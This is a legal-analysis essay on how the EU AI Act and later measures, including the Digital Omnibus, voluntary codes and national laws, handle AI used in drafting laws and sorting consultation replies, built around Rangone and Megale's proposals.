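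The right to be heard fits less well. Article 41 of the Charter grants it "before any individual measure which would affect him or her adversely". It protects a landlord whom an authority is about to fine, but gives landlords no right to be heard before a new decree that will bind them all. The EU courts drew this distinction in the *Atlanta* case in the 1990s, when banana importers argued that the legislator should have heard them before adopting new import rules. Citizens' participation in EU rule-making rests on Article 11 of the Treaty on European Union, which requires the institutions to let people make their views known and the Commission to consult widely. These duties are much harder for one person to enforce than the right to be heard. Rangone's 2025 wording is therefore better than her earlier one.

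It also makes the gap harder to close, because the Act mostly deals with products that harm people. Almada and Petit argue in *The EU AI Act* that by combining product safety with fundamental rights, the Act risks providing too little of both. Misgrouped replies make the ministry's picture of public opinion less accurate, but they don't clearly injure any particular person. The Act has few tools for this kind of harm, although its first article lists democracy and the rule of law among the things it is meant to protect.

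Another objection is that the EU may lack the power to do more. Rangone and Megale cite the legal scholar Martin Ebers, who points out that the Union has no general competence to harmonise national law on human rights. The Act therefore relies largely on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows common rules for the internal market. Rangone and Megale call the issue crucial but leave it to others. The Union must also respect the member states' constitutional structures. The Charter binds national authorities only when they implement EU law, so it might not cover a purely national decree on alarms.

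This objection has some force against rules on how a national parliament uses software it wrote for itself. It is much weaker against duties on companies that sell drafting tools across the EU, since those are ordinary market rules. The Act also already regulates AI in national courts, policing and border control, which are about as sensitive as drafting. The objection doesn't apply when the Union makes its own rules, because competence over member states is then irrelevant. The Act applies to EU institutions, and the European Parliament and Council confirmed in 2026 that the European Data Protection Supervisor oversees the systems these institutions use. Legislators could have listed the software the Commission uses to sort replies to its own consultations without affecting any national parliament.

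## Her proposed remedies and how they were received

In 2023, Rangone wanted national statutes. By 2025, she and Megale preferred guidelines and voluntary codes, largely because the AI Act had become harder to change once Parliament and the Council adopted it.

### From national statutes to voluntary codes

Rangone first proposed an international remedy. According to her author page at The Regulatory Review, she used a December 2022 essay to ask the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, for recommendations on AI in rule-making.

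In 2023, while the AI Act was still under negotiation, Rangone proposed that each country pass a statute giving regulators the power to use AI and setting principles for its use, including human involvement, transparency, explainability and security. Each regulator would then adapt these principles to its own work. Parliaments would write their own rules, binding or not, because their procedures are more political and more flexible. Rangone preferred software that authorities build themselves. For software they buy, the statute would set minimum conditions to prevent private suppliers from making rules in practice.

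Legislators had settled the Act's text by May 2024, and Rangone and Megale based their next remedies on it. In his section of their chapter, Megale suggests widening the "democratic processes" category in Annex III and leaving the details to a checklist from the European Commission. The checklist would combine fixed criteria about the type of system with criteria about how an authority uses it. Legislators and regulators could use the checklist to decide whether human oversight is mandatory, and in what form.

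In the chapter's final section, which they wrote together, they also propose that authorities label every core and quasi-core use, even if AI only helped with a first draft. The label would state what the software did, in which parts of the document, and what people contributed. For the decree on carbon monoxide alarms, it might state that a language model drafted the section on fines and two ministry lawyers rewrote it. This is stricter than Article 50 of the Act, under which a proper human review can exempt a ministry from labelling. Under the proposal, the ministry would still have to label the document and disclose the review.

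In the 2025 article, Rangone prefers Commission guidelines where the Act is unclear and codes of conduct for the uses it overlooks. Such a code could extend the fundamental rights impact assessment to those uses. She ranks national rules and self-regulation second because they would differ from country to country. The European AI Board, which represents the member states, has no authority to revise them, unlike its counterpart under data protection law.

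### Safeguards for each tier

Rangone and Megale set out the safeguards twice in the 2025 article, both times in parts that Rangone wrote, and the two lists differ.

| Tier | Part II | Part V |
|---|---|---|
| Core | Human involvement, with lawyers and computer scientists working together; disclosure of the systems; public data; open-source software, or reasons for choosing something else; named sources; cybersecurity | Human oversight by experts from different backgrounds; transparency; explainability; public data |
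| Quasi-core | Transparency and public data, which "might be sufficient", but also a "key" role for people | Transparency and public data |
| Ancillary | A public register of uses | General information about each authority's uses |

The difference matters most for quasi-core uses such as impact assessment. Part II says that people should weigh the advantages against the disadvantages. Part V omits this, although the 2024 chapter called for human oversight of both core and quasi-core uses. Taken literally, Part V would let a ministry disclose its software and data and then let the software decide whether the alarms are worth their cost. Rangone almost certainly doesn't mean this. Her principle that uses should be classified case by case could resolve the problem, because software that weighs lives against money could be moved up to the core tier. Still, Part II is the better guide, because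 officials who read only the conclusion would miss the most important safeguard.

Rangone wants core systems to learn from and consult data that comes mainly from public institutions, with scientific papers as a second source. A ministry that uses a commercial language model can't meet the training requirement, because these models learn from huge collections of web text. It could meet the consultation requirement by having the model look up current law in an official database. Using public data also doesn't solve the problem of relying on the past.

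### Changing the Act itself

Article 7 lets the Commission add uses to Annex III by delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. As Megale explains in Part IV of the article, the Commission can add uses only under the existing headings, so it can add AI used in law-making only if law-making counts as a "democratic process". He doubts that it does, because he thinks the phrase refers to people expressing a collective will, by voting or taking part in decisions. On his reading, drafting laws and grouping amendments serve democratic government but are not themselves democratic processes.

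People who reply to a consultation are taking part in a decision, so under this definition, as Megale reads it, the Commission might be able to add software that sorts their replies. Megale does not draw this conclusion and lists consultations among the doubtful cases.

For anything outside the headings, Megale points to Article 112. Under that article, the Commission evaluates the Act and reports to Parliament and the Council, which may then reform it. The wider category, which in 2024 he called "a simple way" to protect these uses, would therefore probably need new legislation.

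But Parliament and Council can amend the Act without waiting for that review. They did so in July 2026, less than two years after it entered into force, through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which also added a new ban. Rangone was probably right in 2025 that nobody would adopt a new method of assessing risk. The text was less settled than she assumed, though, and adding a use to Annex III would have been a much smaller change than adopting a new method.

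### What a voluntary code could secure

Under Article 95, providers and deployers can draw up codes of conduct that apply some or all of the high-risk duties to other systems. Megale explains that the codes should have clear objectives and indicators for measuring progress. Organisations that represent deployers can also write codes, and he suggests that the Inter-Parliamentary Union, the global organisation of national parliaments, could write one for law-making.

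If the ministry preparing the alarm decree signs such a code, it publicly promises to log how its software groups consultation replies and to have officials check a sample. Members of parliament and journalists can then hold it to that promise. The ministry can also write these duties into its contract with the supplier, much as Rangone proposed in 2023. This binds the supplier, but only the ministry can enforce the contract.

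Nobody has the same power over the ministry, which chooses the indicators, measures them and decides what to publish. It could choose the share of replies that the software groups correctly, and the misleading chart of the invented consultation would score 100%. A better indicator would be whether the summary gives the totals for and against, but a ministry that wants its decree adopted has little reason to choose it.

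Extending the fundamental rights impact assessment would at least make officials consider who could be affected, but a voluntary version would be even weaker than the compulsory one.

The technical content of a code would also be hard to write. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 for standards on high-risk systems. The standard on quality management appeared in October 2026, and the rest are still in development. A ministry that wanted to follow the high-risk duties voluntarily would have to work out many of the details itself.

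As Rangone and Megale describe them, none of these remedies gives citizens a right they can enforce. A ministry that breaks its code has not infringed the Act, so a tenant whose reply it mishandled has no grounds for complaint. Commission guidelines can interpret existing duties but cannot create new ones. A public register would let the tenant find out that the ministry used AI, but it would not oblige anyone to correct the mistake.

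A national statute could do more by making a human check of the groups a condition for adopting the decree. A court might then annul a decree that the ministry adopted without the check. Rangone's 2023 proposal does not go this far, since it sets out principles but no remedy for breaking them. But administrative courts hold authorities to the conditions a statute places on their power, so the option she now ranks second is the most likely to lead to an enforceable right.

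Parliaments are a harder case because a parliament that broke its own rules on AI would answer mainly to itself. Bresciani and Palmirani point out in *Constitutional Opportunities and Risks of AI in the law making process* (2024) that parliamentary autonomy leaves legislators with fewer formal constraints on procedure, although people still expect those procedures to protect democratic legitimacy.

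Megale sees advantages in self-regulation because it lets legislators and regulators examine each use as it arises, set up procedures for finding and investigating errors, and avoid outside influence. Avoiding outside influence is a strong argument for self-regulation by parliaments, because a government body that supervised their drafting software could interfere with their independence. The argument is much weaker for ministries, which courts and parliaments already supervise.

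### The 2026 essay and the Digital Omnibus

In her March 2026 essay for The Regulatory Review, Rangone repeats that tools for law-making may escape scrutiny, but offers no specific remedy. Much of the essay discusses the complaint that the EU regulates AI too heavily and invests too little in it. She says the Act has over 1,000 recitals, articles and annexes. The version adopted in 2024 has 306 (180 recitals, 113 articles and 13 annexes), so her figure is far too high unless it includes subdivisions such as paragraphs.

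Rangone adds that guidelines, standards and codes make the framework even more complex, and reports the criticism that together they amount to overregulation. Guidelines and codes are the instruments she had preferred a year earlier. She does not discuss this tension, but the two positions are compatible, because one more code for uses that currently have almost no rules would add little to the overall amount of regulation.

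The essay also weakens the case for leaving the matter to member states. Rangone warns against "gold-plating", in which national legislators add requirements to EU law, and against national rules that diverge too far. She notes that Italy, Spain and Ireland have chosen supervisory authorities under government influence. Such an authority would be badly placed to investigate a ministry's drafting software.

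Rangone criticised the Digital Omnibus while it was still a Commission proposal. She objected to delaying the high-risk duties shortly before they were due to apply. She also opposed dropping the registration of systems that providers exempt from the high-risk class because they perform only narrow or preparatory tasks. She argued that such systems can still do harm, for example by selecting taxpayers for investigation or making errors about an asylum seeker's origin. She also objected to the wider permission to process sensitive data when looking for bias, and to the fast-track procedure, which went ahead without a full public consultation or impact assessment.

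The final law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, meets one of these objections by keeping the registration duty and reducing only the information that providers must submit. Legislators considered registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". But they delayed the high-risk duties and widened the permission to process sensitive data. Rangone feared that companies would use this permission to get around data protection, though in her own field it could help ministries check consultation software for bias.

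The Omnibus left the gap in law-making unchanged. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release on the vote, presents the Omnibus as a simplification that keeps the Act's main provisions and its risk-based approach. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real", but she objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. Legislators justified the Omnibus mainly by citing late standards, delays in setting up national supervision and a heavier compliance burden than they had expected. These concerns would not lead them to add another high-risk use.

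### Guidelines and rules outside the Act

The Commission issued guidelines on Article 50 in 2026, as Megale had hoped, but did not adopt the broad reading of "interaction" that he wanted. Its guidelines on high-risk systems were still a draft in September 2026, according to the European Partnership for Democracy.

The European Commission's service desk offers worked examples on justice and democratic processes, which are the closest thing to the checklist in the 2024 chapter. None of them involves drafting laws, sorting consultation replies or assessing the impact of a proposal. One covers software that tracks which amendments elected officials submit. The Commission does not class this software as high-risk because it informs people and does not aim to influence an election.

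The court examples show how a checklist for rule-making could work. Software that only transcribes a hearing is not high-risk, but it could become high-risk if it also summarises or selects the key arguments. Software that only groups similar claims could qualify for an exemption as preparatory work. If the same system also suggests text for the judgment, the Commission assesses all its functions together and treats it as high-risk.

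By the same logic, a ministry could use AI to transcribe its meetings without special safeguards, but it would need safeguards for a program that grouped consultation replies and then drafted the ministry's response. It might also need them for summarising a bill for a minister, although Rangone counts that task as ancillary. The Commission already has workable criteria and lacks only a legal basis for applying them to rule-making.

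Italy's AI law, Law 132 of 2025, resembles Rangone's 2023 proposal in some respects. It allows public administrations to use AI in support of their decisions, requires them to keep that use traceable, and leaves a person responsible for the result. But its wording refers to administrative measures and proceedings, which fits individual decisions, such as a fine on one landlord, better than general rules, such as a decree that binds all landlords. It also addresses administrations, so it does not regulate how parliament drafts statutes. The Inter-Parliamentary Union's guidelines on AI cover parliaments, but they are not binding.

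The broadest instrument is a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. Presno Linera and Meuwese analyse it alongside the AI Act in *Regulating AI from Europe* (2025). The treaty covers public authorities' use of AI without depending on a list like Annex III, so in principle it suits drafting and consultation better than the Act does. But it lets states choose how to meet their obligation to protect democratic processes, so a tenant would still depend on national law.

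### Agreement from other scholars

Bresciani and Palmirani (2025) conclude that the AI Act applies to national parliaments but imposes "relatively minimal" obligations, so each parliament must take the risks seriously itself. This supports the diagnosis in Rangone and Megale's 2025 article, but their remedy is closer to the self-regulation that Rangone ranks second than to a European code.

Their agreement does not show that the article influenced them. Influence in the other direction is easier to trace, because Rangone and Megale's 2024 chapter cites Bresciani and Palmirani's earlier work for the concern that AI could limit legislators' independent judgment. The Commission's guidelines answered Megale's question about what "interaction" means, but this does not show that Megale prompted them, since every company with a chatbot needed the same answer.
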